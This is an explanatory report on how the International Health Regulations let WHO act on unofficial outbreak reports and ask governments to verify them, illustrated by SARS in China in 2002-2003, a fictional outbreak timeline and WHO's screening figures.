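# WHO's power to act on unofficial outbreak reports and ask states to verify them, and whether an AI body could do the same

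## How WHO may question a government about a reported outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, has 194 member states and administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on the international spread of disease. Since 2007 the IHR have given WHO the right to act on outbreak reports from newspapers, doctors, charities, scientists and other sources outside the government concerned. WHO can ask the government whether such a report is true, and the government has to answer within 24 hours. Under the older rules WHO could use only what governments themselves reported. Anyone who set up an international organisation to question states about artificial intelligence incidents would also have to decide whether it could use unofficial sources, since early word of an incident might well come from a leak or from the company involved.

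The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the present rules on 23 May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. The Assembly amended them in 2014, 2022 and 2024. WHO's *International Health Regulations*, an overview page on its website, lists 196 "States Parties", the countries bound by the rules. These are the 194 WHO members, plus the Holy See and Liechtenstein. The latest text took effect on 19 September 2025, and in spring 2026 it applied to 182 of the 196. WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025) confirms that some states had rejected the 2024 amendments.

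Which version of the International Health Regulations binds a state hardly affects WHO's power to question its government. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which announced the latest changes, marks every altered word and shows no changes to the clauses that let WHO take up an unofficial report and demand an answer. In the consolidated text, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, those clauses are in Articles 5, 9, 10 and 11.

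### Why a government might keep quiet

A state that reports an outbreak can lose a great deal of money. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a new and sometimes fatal pneumonia, and cites an estimate that the epidemic cost the world economy 40 billion US dollars. Formal restrictions by other states cause some of this damage, and the rest comes from travellers and firms that choose to stay away, which a treaty can do little to prevent.

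*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes the rules before 2005, which by the end covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever and confined WHO to information from governments. States often failed to report these diseases, and when they did report, other states routinely imposed excessive curbs on trade and travel. Presumably each habit encouraged the other. A government that kept silent could also keep WHO from acting, because WHO had no other information it could lawfully use.

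Even a government that thinks only of its own interest can sometimes do better by reporting an outbreak than by hiding it. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, point out that a report can bring medical help, including vaccines, as well as restrictions. Baker and Fidler add that governments have less reason to hide an outbreak when WHO has access to non-government sources, and they cite SARS in 2002–2003 as evidence.

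A rough calculation shows how the chance of being found out affects a government's incentive to conceal an outbreak. Let L be the harm to the government from reporting promptly, and let D be the extra harm if it tries to conceal the outbreak and fails, from a larger epidemic, harsher restrictions and lost trust. If word gets out with probability p, the expected harm from concealment is p × (L + D), so concealment is better for the government only while p is below L / (L + D). If D is half of L, that threshold is two-thirds. Newspapers, charities and foreign laboratories all raise p, provided that somebody can act on what they report. The calculation leaves out governments that do not know about outbreaks in their own provinces, and it offers little reassurance about states that control both the press and the laboratories, where p is already low.

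### What governments must report unasked

Normally, a state reports an event to WHO before WHO asks about it. This official report is called a "notification". An "event" is any outbreak of disease or any occurrence that could lead to one, whatever the cause, so a chemical spill may qualify. Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO of every event on its territory that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Only WHO's Director-General, its chief executive, can determine that one exists, after hearing from an Emergency Committee of experts.

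The reporting state does not have to reach that conclusion itself. It answers a short questionnaire in Annex 2. Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, a set of slides from WHO's public health intelligence unit, reduces the questionnaire to four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO. Smallpox, polio, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza require notification regardless of the answers.

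Every state must have a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO keeps its own Contact Points open on the same terms. The Focal Point is a channel of communication. It need not have laboratories or investigators, and the duty to assess an event falls on the state as a whole. (The 2024 amendments also require a National IHR Authority, which coordinates the application of the rules inside the country. A state may give both jobs to one office.)

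Annex 1 requires each state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and Article 6 then requires it to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A government that discovers an outbreak itself can therefore take up to three days to notify WHO and still meet the deadline.

Article 8 provides for "consultation" on events that do not require notification, in particular those about which the state knows too little to complete the questionnaire. The 2024 amendments changed the wording from a state "may" keep WHO advised of such events to a state "should" do so. In treaties of this kind, "shall" creates a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so much of WHO's power to question states depends on which of these words the drafters chose.

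### From a rumour to a formal question

Article 5.4 requires WHO to collect information about events through its own surveillance, without waiting for the Focal Points to report them, and to assess whether the events could spread across borders or interfere with international traffic. The verb is "shall", so WHO would breach the rules if it stopped this surveillance. WHO staff use the term "signal" for a report that has passed a first screening and may point to a real event.

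Article 9.1 of the IHR covers "other reports", meaning any that reach WHO by a route other than notification or consultation. "Unofficial reports" is a plainer name but an inexact one, since a report from a neighbouring government also counts. The article does not list acceptable sources or require a minimum level of proof. WHO "may" take such a report into account, but if it does, it must assess the report by established epidemiological principles and then tell the state where the event is supposedly happening.

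The main restraint on this power is that WHO must consult the state concerned and "attempt to obtain verification" from it before taking any action based on an unofficial report. This rule delays WHO's response and alerts a government with something to hide. One proposal during the talks on the 2024 amendments would have deleted it. A Review Committee of experts, which WHO convened to examine all the proposals, gave several reasons for caution in its February 2023 report. WHO needs accurate information to judge a risk, and it may be unable to get anything authoritative without the government. Bypassing the government could also damage the relationship on which later information depends. Asking first also guards against disinformation, which anyone can send to WHO for free. The committee saw a case for letting WHO act immediately in urgent situations, and suggested deleting only the words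 that require it to ask before taking any action. The drafters left the rule unchanged.

Article 9.1 says WHO must "attempt" to get an answer, which does not require it to succeed. On the plain wording, a government therefore cannot stop WHO from acting indefinitely by ignoring the question, although the article does not say when an attempt has failed.

Under Article 10.1, WHO is not only permitted but required ("shall") to send the state a verification request when an unofficial report concerns an event that may constitute a PHEIC. It must also tell the state which reports it is trying to verify. In practice, WHO seems to apply a slightly higher bar. Hamblion gives the reason for sending a request as "strong indications of international public health implications", which is more than a bare possibility. WHO sends requests through its regional Contact Points and country offices.

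WHO makes many inquiries before and alongside the formal request. It has a presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, and according to *Global public health intelligence*, an account of its working practices, staff may first ask national authorities, colleagues in the country or region, other UN agencies or technical partners. Only a formal request to the Focal Point starts the time limit for a reply.

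Article 10.2 sets out what the state then owes:

- an initial reply or acknowledgement, within 24 hours;
- the public health information available on the event, also within 24 hours;
- the further details that an assessment under Article 6 calls for, such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths, with no separate deadline.

The two 24-hour limits appear to run at the same time, starting from the moment of the request. *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a summary table from the health charity Resolve to Save Lives, shows the acknowledgement and the information due together. On this reading, a state that WHO has questioned gets one day, rather than the three days given to a state that found the outbreak unprompted.

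A government has to send WHO only the information it has "available", so a ministry that has collected nothing can truthfully send nothing, and sometimes it will not be evading the question. Wilson, McDougall and Upshur (2005), in *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma*, note that during SARS the Canadian federal government depended on Ontario to share its case data voluntarily, because outbreaks fell under provincial jurisdiction. The poor flow of data limited what the federal government could tell WHO. Provinces have reasons to withhold data, including fear for the local economy and dislike of federal scrutiny. Under the IHR, WHO questions only the national government, so the 24-hour limit does not make a province share its data faster.

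Whatever the state replies, Article 10.3 obliges WHO to offer help once it has information about a possible PHEIC. WHO must offer to work with the state to assess how far the disease might spread, whether it might disrupt international traffic and whether the control measures are adequate. It can also offer foreign experts to support the national authorities in on-site assessments, but the state may decline any of this help.

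Under Article 10.4, if a state does not accept WHO's offer of collaboration and the size of the risk justifies it, WHO "should" share what it knows with the other States Parties, while still encouraging the state to accept and taking its views into account. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should". This is the only change in that round that directly addresses what happens after a government refuses to cooperate, and it encourages WHO to share the information without requiring it to. WHO still decides whether the risk is large enough.

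### An invented outbreak, hour by hour

Suppose dock workers in a river port in Maravia, a fictional country, start dying of a fever. WHO sends its formal request at noon on a Tuesday, and the hours in the table run from then.

| Hour | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| −28 | A regional newspaper reports eleven deaths among dock workers in ten days. The health ministry makes no statement. | None yet |
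| −22 | A nurse with a foreign charity writes to WHO's country office about fourteen patients, two of them hospital staff. | Article 5.4: WHO collects information |
| −3 | WHO staff compare the two accounts. Sick hospital staff and a busy port make international spread plausible. An informal call to the ministry yields nothing. | Article 9.1: WHO assesses the report |
| 0 | WHO's regional Contact Point sends the Focal Point a verification request, with a summary of what it has heard. | Article 10.1 |
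| 9 | The Focal Point acknowledges the request and says that it has asked the province for figures. | Article 10.2(a) |
| 24 | The Focal Point reports seven deaths from a fever of unknown cause, with samples on their way to the capital. | Article 10.2(b) |
| 26 | WHO offers laboratory support and a team of specialists. | Article 10.3 |
| 44 | The ministry declines and says that the situation is under control. | No deadline applies |
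| 50 | WHO judges the risk to neighbouring ports serious, hears the ministry's objections and alerts the other States Parties in confidence. | Articles 10.4 and 11 |

The first official figures come more than two days after the newspaper story, even though Maravia has met every deadline. No deadline applied for the first 28 hours, because the IHR do not limit how long WHO may take before it asks for verification.

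If Maravia's Focal Point had not responded within 24 hours, Maravia would have broken Article 10.2, but no automatic consequence would have followed. Some lateness is common; according to Hamblion's slides, 66 per cent of the replies in 2022 took 24 to 48 hours. WHO would by then have attempted verification, so Article 9.1 would no longer have prevented it from acting on the report.

The ministry might instead have answered on time that the deaths were due to seasonal malaria and that nothing unusual was happening. In WHO's working practice, staff discard a signal or keep monitoring it when a reply removes the reasons for selecting it. They could still doubt the ministry and keep asking the nurse, but they would have no independent way to examine the patients.

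### What verification means, and who learns the source

Article 1 of the IHR defines verification as information that a state gives WHO to confirm the status of an event on its own territory. In arms control, by contrast, the word usually suggests inspectors who check a government's claims. Because only the state can verify a report under the IHR, a report may be true and well documented by three hospitals and a foreign laboratory, yet remain legally unverified until the state responds. The ministry in Maravia that blames malaria has, at least formally, done what the rules require.

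The state also controls "inspection", which Article 1 defines as an examination of places, baggage, goods or vehicles by the state's "competent authority" or under its supervision. Hamblion describes an internal WHO rapid risk assessment that uses whatever information is available and is meant to reflect WHO's independent judgement, including on whether the country can cope. But this assessment is desk work, and WHO does not publish it.

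Article 9.1 makes it the default to disclose who reported an outbreak to WHO. WHO must make the information it has received available to the States Parties, and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". The article does not specify what would justify confidentiality, who decides, or whether the source has any say. Even in a justified case, WHO may protect the source but does not have to.

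The Review Committee observed that neither the existing article nor the proposed amendments addressed whether WHO must take reasonable steps to protect its sources, and the 2024 text does not address it either. Article 45 limits the handling of personal data, and one could argue that this covers an informant's name, but the article opens with health information about identifiable people and does not mention informants.

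Disclosing the source by default is harmless when the source is a newspaper article, since the government can read it too. It is riskier for the nurse in the river port. WHO must tell Maravia which reports it wants verified, and an account of fourteen patients and two sick colleagues may identify its author even with the name removed. Still, a government that has to answer an accusation within a day can answer better if it knows where the accusation came from, and openness about sources makes it harder to feed WHO malicious rumours. The drafters gave priority to these reasons and left the protection of informants to WHO's discretion.

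### What WHO may pass on

Article 11(1) then requires WHO to send all States Parties, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. This covers information that WHO receives under Articles 5 to 10, including unofficial reports. WHO usually shares it through the Event Information Site, a closed website for the Focal Points. It first sends a draft notice to the affected country's Focal Point for what Hamblion calls "an accuracy check". WHO publishes notices to the public as Disease Outbreak News, which roughly 10 to 50 people handle before it appears.

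The second paragraph then takes a good part of this back. WHO may not make certain information generally available to other states, unless the state that supplied it agrees or one of several conditions holds:

- the Director-General has determined that the event is a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
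- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

The restriction applies to information that governments give WHO under Articles 6, 8 and 9.2. These articles cover notifications, consultations, and reports by one state about a risk it has found outside its own territory, for example in a sick traveller. A state's report of an imported case is therefore restricted, even though it concerns another country's outbreak. The restriction does not cover information under Article 9.1, such as what WHO hears from a newspaper or a nurse, although other restrictions may apply.

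This gives governments a reason to report to WHO, even though it means the better information is shared less freely. A ministry that notifies WHO gains some control over who hears of the event. If it stays silent, WHO is left with material that the second paragraph does not restrict. The list also omits Article 10, so the status of a reply to a verification request is somewhat unclear. Case data that a state supplies as part of an Article 6 assessment seems to be protected in the same way as a notification, but a bare acknowledgement or denial is not obviously protected.

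There are still limits on how WHO may use unofficial reports. It must try to verify them before it acts, and Article 11.3 requires it to consult the affected state if it intends to release information, though the state cannot veto the release. Article 11.4 lets WHO publish the restricted kind of information once it has been shared with other states, if other information about the event is already public and there is a need for an authoritative account. No matching rule covers unofficial reports, but WHO can publish them under its general mandate. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*, an article on Disease Outbreak News, traces that mandate to WHO's constitution as well as to the IHR.

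### No right of entry, no penalty, no compulsory court

A government that refuses to cooperate faces few consequences under WHO's Regulations. WHO cannot send anyone into the country uninvited. Under the strongest relevant provision, Article 10.3, WHO offers help with an assessment. Even if the state accepts, the national authorities conduct the assessment, with foreign support.

The IHR also set no penalty, such as a fine, suspension of rights or trade measure, for a state that misses the 24-hour limit or lies in its reply. States report each year on how they apply the rules, but they assess themselves. The 2024 amendments set up a committee of all States Parties to help with implementation, particularly cooperation and financing. The new Article 54 bis describes the committee as "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

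Disputes between states go to negotiation or mediation, and then, if both sides agree, to the Director-General. Arbitration is binding only on states that have declared in advance that they accept it. Under Article 56, a dispute between a state and WHO itself goes to the Health Assembly. A dispute over an unanswered verification request would probably be of this kind. The Assembly is a political body, and a member state accused of concealment can vote in it.

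WHO can still proceed without the state's cooperation. Under Article 12, the Director-General must consult the affected government before determining that a PHEIC exists. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the Emergency Committee, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The government may present its case to the committee but cannot have the meeting postponed. The Director-General can also consider scientific evidence and "other relevant information", so there may be evidence to act on even if the government's reply contains none. A PHEIC leads to temporary recommendations, which are only advice but can include refusing entry to people from the affected area.

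Governments can resent pressure from WHO. Wilson and colleagues report a perception in Canada that WHO's travel advisory during SARS was unwarranted and badly hurt Toronto's economy. They warned that federal states might come to see such measures as punishment for constitutional arrangements they could not help. The United States announced in 2005 that it would apply the rules in a way consistent with its federal system. The Review Committee considered proposals to tighten Article 10 with short deadlines for accepting WHO's help and consequences for refusing it. It concluded that many of them would make the article punitive and might be counterproductive, because verification depends on good faith.

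That argument is reasonable for governments that are slow or short of staff, which may well be the majority. It is weaker for a government that has decided to conceal an outbreak. Such a government is already acting in bad faith, and WHO can penalize it only by exposing the outbreak, which brings on the losses of trade and travel it was trying to avoid. The threat of exposure will change its mind beforehand only if it expects WHO to tell other states soon. Because the rule is only that WHO "should" tell them when the risk justifies it and after taking the government's views into account, the government has plenty of room to hope that WHO will delay or stay silent.

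## SARS in China, 2002–2003

WHO began routinely asking governments about rumoured outbreaks early in 1997, ten years before it had a legal right to an answer. It called this "outbreak verification". Two earlier outbreaks led to the practice. When pneumonic plague struck the Indian city of Surat in 1994, health officials in Canada and at WHO first heard of it from the news media. The following year, an Ebola outbreak in Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, swamped WHO's switchboards. "All we had was a fax machine," David Heymann, who went on to build WHO's outbreak programme, recalled in *Openness is key in fight against disease outbreaks* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2006).

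Governments had no legal duty to answer WHO's questions about an unexplained pneumonia. The IHR then in force dated from 1969 and had covered only three diseases since the Health Assembly removed smallpox in 1981.

### Outbreak verification from 1997

*Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes the routine and was written by WHO staff who took part in it. A team in Geneva collected reports and looked for serious or unexpectedly high illness and death, potential to spread across borders, interference with travel or trade, or a likely need for foreign help. The first three criteria closely resemble the questions that states now answer under Annex 2. The team emailed the details to WHO's regional office, which asked the country's health authorities about them, usually through WHO's representative there. The team could also ask the Red Cross or the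 medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières what they knew.

The Canadian health ministry supplied much of the raw information through the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), software that picks out news of disease from press agencies, newspapers and medical journals. Development began in 1997 and, according to the Bulletin, GPHIN launched in 1999, so WHO was presumably using a trial version for most of the period that Grein and colleagues studied. Another source was ProMED, a free email list on which doctors and others post reports of unusual disease.

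Between July 1997 and July 1999 the team circulated reports of 246 outbreaks to a list that grew to about 800 subscribers, including national health authorities, UN agencies and charities. In 71 per cent of cases the first report came from an unofficial source. Unofficial sources supplied more first reports than official ones in every WHO region, and also for cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases governments were legally required to report. The team usually verified important events within 48 hours, and only two of the 246 outbreaks later proved unsubstantiated.

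It followed up 69 further events without circulating them. Of these, 58 were not outbreaks or had no international importance. Four were unsubstantiated: two reports of smallpox, one of yellow fever and one of a viral haemorrhagic fever. The team could not complete its inquiries into the other seven. It later reassessed the 62 resolved events and found none that it should have treated as internationally important. Across both groups, 6 of 315 events, about 2 per cent, were unsubstantiated, and another 2 per cent stayed open.

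These are good results for a system that relied on voluntary cooperation, but they cover only the small share of reports that the team selected. The 2 per cent figure is therefore not an error rate for newspapers and email lists. The seven open cases might also involve governments that had something to hide. Unofficial sources were more numerous but no quicker. For outbreaks with a known start date, the median delay before the first report reached WHO was 18 days, about the same for official and unofficial sources. For acute respiratory disease, it was more than 50 days.

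When WHO asked a government about a possible outbreak, it also offered help, such as transport for laboratory samples or a field team. According to WHO's progress report *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (24 March 2003), this support made countries more willing to report. The report gives the example of the largest Ebola outbreak recorded up to then, in which the affected country notified WHO as soon as it suspected the first cases and its borders stayed open throughout. Governments could also count on some discretion, because WHO kept the circulated list confidential and its public Disease Outbreak News carried only outbreaks that officials had confirmed.

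### December 2002: an accurate answer about influenza

The first known SARS patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. Late that month, GPHIN picked up media reports of an influenza outbreak in mainland China, and an American surveillance network noticed similar reports about Beijing and Guangzhou, Guangdong's capital. GPHIN had started scanning Chinese-language news only that year, and its analysts translated little more than some of the headlines.

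WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December and received a detailed reply on 12 December (Heymann and Rodier, 2004, *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*). Chinese investigators had examined 23 influenza viruses and confirmed all but one as type B, a common seasonal type. The number of cases was normal for the time of year. WHO found the reply reassuring and took it as a sign that China's influenza surveillance was working.

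The reply was probably true. Epidemiologists who reviewed the cases in 2003 concluded that Guangdong had had two outbreaks at once, one of influenza and one that now looks like the first wave of SARS. The second appeared in small, seemingly unrelated clusters across several municipalities. WHO's questions arose from reports of influenza and were answered through the influenza surveillance system. Officials in Beijing may not have known about the other outbreak, so it is hard to call the reply concealment. China took a week to answer the first request, which would be late under today's deadlines, but sent laboratory results about a day after the second, which would be roughly on time.

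The weakness here was mainly that the question was too narrow, not that the government was unwilling to reply. Asking about a rumour checks only that rumour, so a correct answer about influenza could not reveal a disease nobody had asked about. Heymann and Rodier record no further request to China before the outbreak became public two months later.

### February 2003: a hundred deaths, or five

In early February 2003, the disease was spreading among hospital staff in Guangdong, but Chinese law discouraged officials from saying so. *China's position in negotiating the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Huang, 2014) explains that regulations under the State Secrets Law classed any occurrence of infectious disease as a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorized, announced it. People in the province still spread the news through millions of phone and internet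 messages.

On 10 February, WHO's Beijing office received an email about an infectious disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The same day, ProMED published *Pneumonia* (Cunnion, 2003), in which Stephen Cunnion, a public health consultant, passed on a message and asked whether anyone knew more. The sender had an acquaintance in Guangzhou, met in a teachers' chat room, who reported closed hospitals and deaths. The story was at least third-hand when it reached subscribers. ProMED's editors added a statement by Hong Kong's health secretary that his department had already been in touch with Guangdong about the pneumonia there. Hong Kong was therefore making its own inquiries before WHO had any official information.

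On 11 February, Guangzhou's health bureau told the press about more than 100 cases, and the Ministry of Health reported 300 cases and five deaths in Guangdong province to WHO. The next day the ministry added that the outbreak dated back to 16 November. WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), a public notice of 14 February, corrects the total to 305 cases and repeats the Chinese authorities' assessment that the outbreak was coming under control.

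The death toll in the email was far too high. At the end of April, Guangdong had still counted only 55 deaths among its confirmed cases. But the sender was right that something serious was happening, and a WHO officer would have been wrong to dismiss the message because of the figure.

It is less certain whether an inquiry from WHO prompted the official report. The Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing International Infectious Disease Outbreaks to Protect Public Health* argues that messages from citizens and posts on ProMED led WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. The timing is consistent with this, but Heymann and Rodier, both senior WHO officials at the time, describe the email and then the Ministry's report without mentioning a request in between. City officials in Guangzhou also had a frightened population to calm, whether or not WHO had asked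 about the outbreak. An inquiry from WHO may have hastened the Ministry's report, but it is a less likely explanation for the city's announcement on the same day.

The report came late. By the time of the email, 86 days had passed since the first known case, and the epidemic in Guangdong had peaked in the first week of February. The assurance that accompanied the figures also proved false. On 21 February Liu Jianlun, a doctor from Guangdong, spent a night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other guests. They carried the disease to Singapore, Toronto and Hanoi, according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2003). WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, its first in a decade, and another on 15 March. By then, several countries and Hong Kong had reported more than 150 new suspected cases.

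### April 2003: a surgeon's letter

A WHO team reached Beijing in late March. On 26 March China raised Guangdong's count to the end of February to 792 cases and 31 deaths. On 2 April WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential journeys to Guangdong and Hong Kong. The government still presented Beijing as safe, and on 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said the city had had 12 cases and three deaths.

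Jiang Yanyong, a retired chief of surgery at a military hospital in Beijing, knew from colleagues that this was untrue. On 4 April he wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong broadcaster, but neither used his letter. On 8 April the American magazine *Time* published his report that a single military hospital, No. 309, had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died.

This gave WHO's team a specific hospital and a number, which were much more useful than a general suspicion. It also pointed to a gap in the official figures, since military hospitals did not report their patients through the civilian system. The team visited military hospitals and on 16 April told reporters in Beijing that the city probably had 100 to 200 cases, compared with that day's official count of 37.

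On 17 April the Communist Party's leadership ordered officials to stop concealing cases. On 20 April the government announced 339 confirmed cases in Beijing, nine times the earlier figure, and 402 suspected ones. The party removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, from their party posts the same day.

The leak seems to have done more than WHO's questions to bring this about. WHO's team had been in the country since late March without changing the capital's figures much, and it had no way of its own to learn what was happening inside army wards. But publication alone was not enough. Eight days after the *Time* article, the official count was still 37, and it jumped only after WHO publicly gave its own estimate. A government can dismiss an army surgeon's claim more easily than an estimate from a UN agency whose staff have been inside the hospitals. This argument rests on the order of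 events, however. China's new leaders had their own reasons to change course, and an epidemic in the capital would have become harder to hide every week, even without Jiang.

WHO's lack of legal power probably made little difference. Calain (2007), in *Exploring the international arena of global public health surveillance*, finds it unclear how WHO could have been more intrusive towards China even if the 2005 rules had been in force. If the minister had given his April figures in reply to a verification request under those rules, he would have broken the rules, but the likely consequence would still have been public embarrassment.

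The episode also set a precedent that could discourage other governments from disclosing outbreaks. On 23 April, three days after Beijing admitted the true scale of its outbreak, WHO extended its advice against travel to cover Beijing and the northern province of Shanxi. Calain considers the epidemiological grounds for this sound, but a government looking only at the dates could conclude that WHO had penalised Beijing for its admission.

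### The resolution of May 2003

The Health Assembly met in Geneva that May, while the epidemic was still under way. States had been slowly revising the IHR since 1995. An early plan to have governments report clinical syndromes rather than named diseases had failed after trials in 22 countries. As late as March 2003, WHO's progress report listed economic harm to countries from invalid unofficial reports as one of the main challenges.

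Less than eight weeks later, Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, offered the Assembly a bolder text in an addendum of 16 May. The addendum has the same title as the progress report, WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003). The draft asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account, validate them and, when necessary, alert the world "after informing the government concerned". It also allowed WHO to conduct "on-the-spot studies", again after informing the government.

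States adopted the resolution, WHA56.28, on 28 May. The final text, the World Health Assembly's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003), keeps the draft's wording on unofficial reports, but states pushed back on two other points. They added that WHO must base any alert on criteria and procedures "jointly developed with Member States". They also rewrote the clause on studies so that WHO would collaborate with national authorities in conducting them, whereas the draft had let WHO proceed after informing the government.

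WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), issued the same day as the resolution, describes it as confirming WHO's authority to verify outbreaks from unofficial sources and to carry out on-the-spot investigations, but leaves out the part about collaboration. The description is fair on unofficial sources, because the Assembly had endorsed what WHO had been doing since 1997. However, the endorsement was a request to the Director-General and did not oblige any government to reply.

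WHO expanded its use of unofficial reports while lawyers were drafting the revised International Health Regulations. In 2004 its Western Pacific office, which covers China, set up what it called "rumour surveillance". Lowbridge, Chiew and colleagues (2020) report in *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region* that Japan paid for one trainee epidemiologist to scan the media every day.

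### What states obtained by 2005

WHO circulated proposals for new rules in January 2004 and consulted governments region by region until July. Formal negotiations followed in November 2004 and in February and May 2005. WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004) attributes objections only to "many" or "some" Member States, so it is difficult to tell which states objected to what. Many wanted WHO teams to enter a country only with its consent. Several asked for support or compensation for states that suffered for reporting an outbreak openly. The IHR met the first request but contain no compensation scheme.

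China is the one state whose position on unofficial reports is reasonably well documented. Huang, drawing on interviews and published work, found that it opposed WHO investigations without consent and at first argued vehemently against a list of specific diseases, fearing that it would have to reveal damaging information. It was more flexible on unofficial reports. Its negotiators had thought of these as "rumours" and accepted them once the text referred to "sources other than notifications or consultations". WHO gave up little by changing the wording, since the new phrase covers every rumour that the old one did. China also wanted to repair its reputation after SARS, which presumably made it harder to argue that WHO should ignore reports from anyone except governments.

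By January 2005 the principle that WHO could act on unofficial reports was hardly in dispute. That month Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, put forward a compromise text, WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005). She placed square brackets around the passages she thought needed most discussion. The articles on unofficial reports and verification, then numbered 7 and 8, have no brackets. A footnote traces the wording on unofficial reports to the 2003 resolution. But between January and May, negotiators changed several of the conditions attached to WHO's new power.

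| Point | Chair's draft, January 2005 | Text adopted in May 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Before WHO acts on an unofficial report | It must consult the state | It must consult the state and attempt to obtain verification |
| Identity of the source | No rule | WHO may keep it confidential only where "duly justified" |
| State's available information on the event | Due "as soon as possible" | Due within 24 hours |
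| If the state declines WHO's help | WHO may share its information with other states | WHO may do so if the size of the risk justifies it, taking the state's views into account |

The change to the deadline favoured WHO. The other changes favoured the state under suspicion, adding to a larger gain that governments had already made. The 2003 resolution required WHO to inform a government before alerting the world, but the chair's draft required it to consult the government before taking any action on an unofficial report, and Article 9 kept this requirement.

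Whelan (2008), in *Negotiating the International Health Regulations*, describes a similar bargain over the power to determine whether an event is an international emergency. Not every delegation was willing at first to give the Director-General this power. Governments knew such a decision could harm them, and they wanted to be sure WHO would consult widely before making it.

WHO had its own reason to accept a duty to consult. "If we are perceived as the policeman, doors will be closed," Rodier told the Bulletin in 2006. What happened in Beijing in April 2003 partly supports that view. WHO's team could visit the military hospitals only because the Chinese authorities let it in, but they did this a week after Jiang's account was published, and the publicity may have influenced them.

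The rule on sources, which the January draft lacked, is the change that matters most to people like Jiang. Jiang had signed his letter, so his name was already public. In 2004 the Chinese military detained him for several weeks after he wrote another letter, to the country's leaders, about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under the rule, the anonymity of a colleague who wrote privately to WHO would have depended on whether its officials found secrecy "duly justified".

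## How WHO screens reports and how fast states reply

WHO staff set aside nearly all the reports they receive without asking a government anything. WHO recorded 471 events worldwide in 2020, according to a WHO (2022) review that focuses on Africa, the Americas and Europe. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives a figure of 472 for 2025, citing WHO's latest yearly report to the Health Assembly. WHO's outbreak verification team followed up 315 events in two years (1997–1999). The yearly caseload has therefore roughly tripled, partly because WHO now also counts earthquakes, chemical accidents and contaminated medicines.

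### What EIOS collects

One of WHO's main tools for finding outbreaks is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). This software gathers online news, social media posts, government web pages, blogs and the output of expert groups. Its language-processing tools help analysts pick out the items worth reading. EIOS does much the same job as GPHIN did during SARS, but it draws on a wider range of sources.

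EIOS dates from 2017, and more than 110 member states and about 30 organisations now use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. A second version, released to users in September 2025, added artificial intelligence, new data sources and a better multilingual interface, according to the EIOS newsletter. Because so many governments have the software, a health ministry can often see a local newspaper story as soon as WHO does, which makes it harder for the ministry to say it had not heard about it.

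WHO receives reports through two other main channels. People send disaster alerts, field reports and surveillance data to dedicated email accounts, which an analyst monitors, including at night and at weekends. GLEWS+, a warning system that WHO runs with the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health, covers diseases that may pass between animals and people.

### From 60,000 items to 35 events

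*International Health Regulations (IHR) Operational processes*, Almiron's slides from WHO's office for the Americas, gives monthly averages for each stage of screening. Hamblion uses the same numbers. The right-hand column below draws on the selection criteria in *Global public health intelligence*.

| Stage | Monthly average | What staff leave behind before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 60,000 | Items with no sign of anything unusual, such as a cluster of deaths or a disease that has returned |
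| Signals detected | 1,000 | Signals that look less serious beside other reports, past trends and expert opinion |
| Signals highlighted for WHO's emergency programme | 40 | Signals that inquiries in the country do not bear out |
| New events | 35 | Events that raise no need for a closer assessment |
| Rapid risk assessments | 5 | |

In the same average month WHO posts ten notices on the Event Information Site and publishes five in Disease Outbreak News.

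Staff highlight only about one item in 1,500. Much of this screening is probably easy, since dozens of outlets can carry the same story and many articles mention a disease without reporting an outbreak. Analysts then keep only one signal in 25, which takes more judgement. They can discard a signal, pursue it, or watch it for up to a week or two to see whether it grows.

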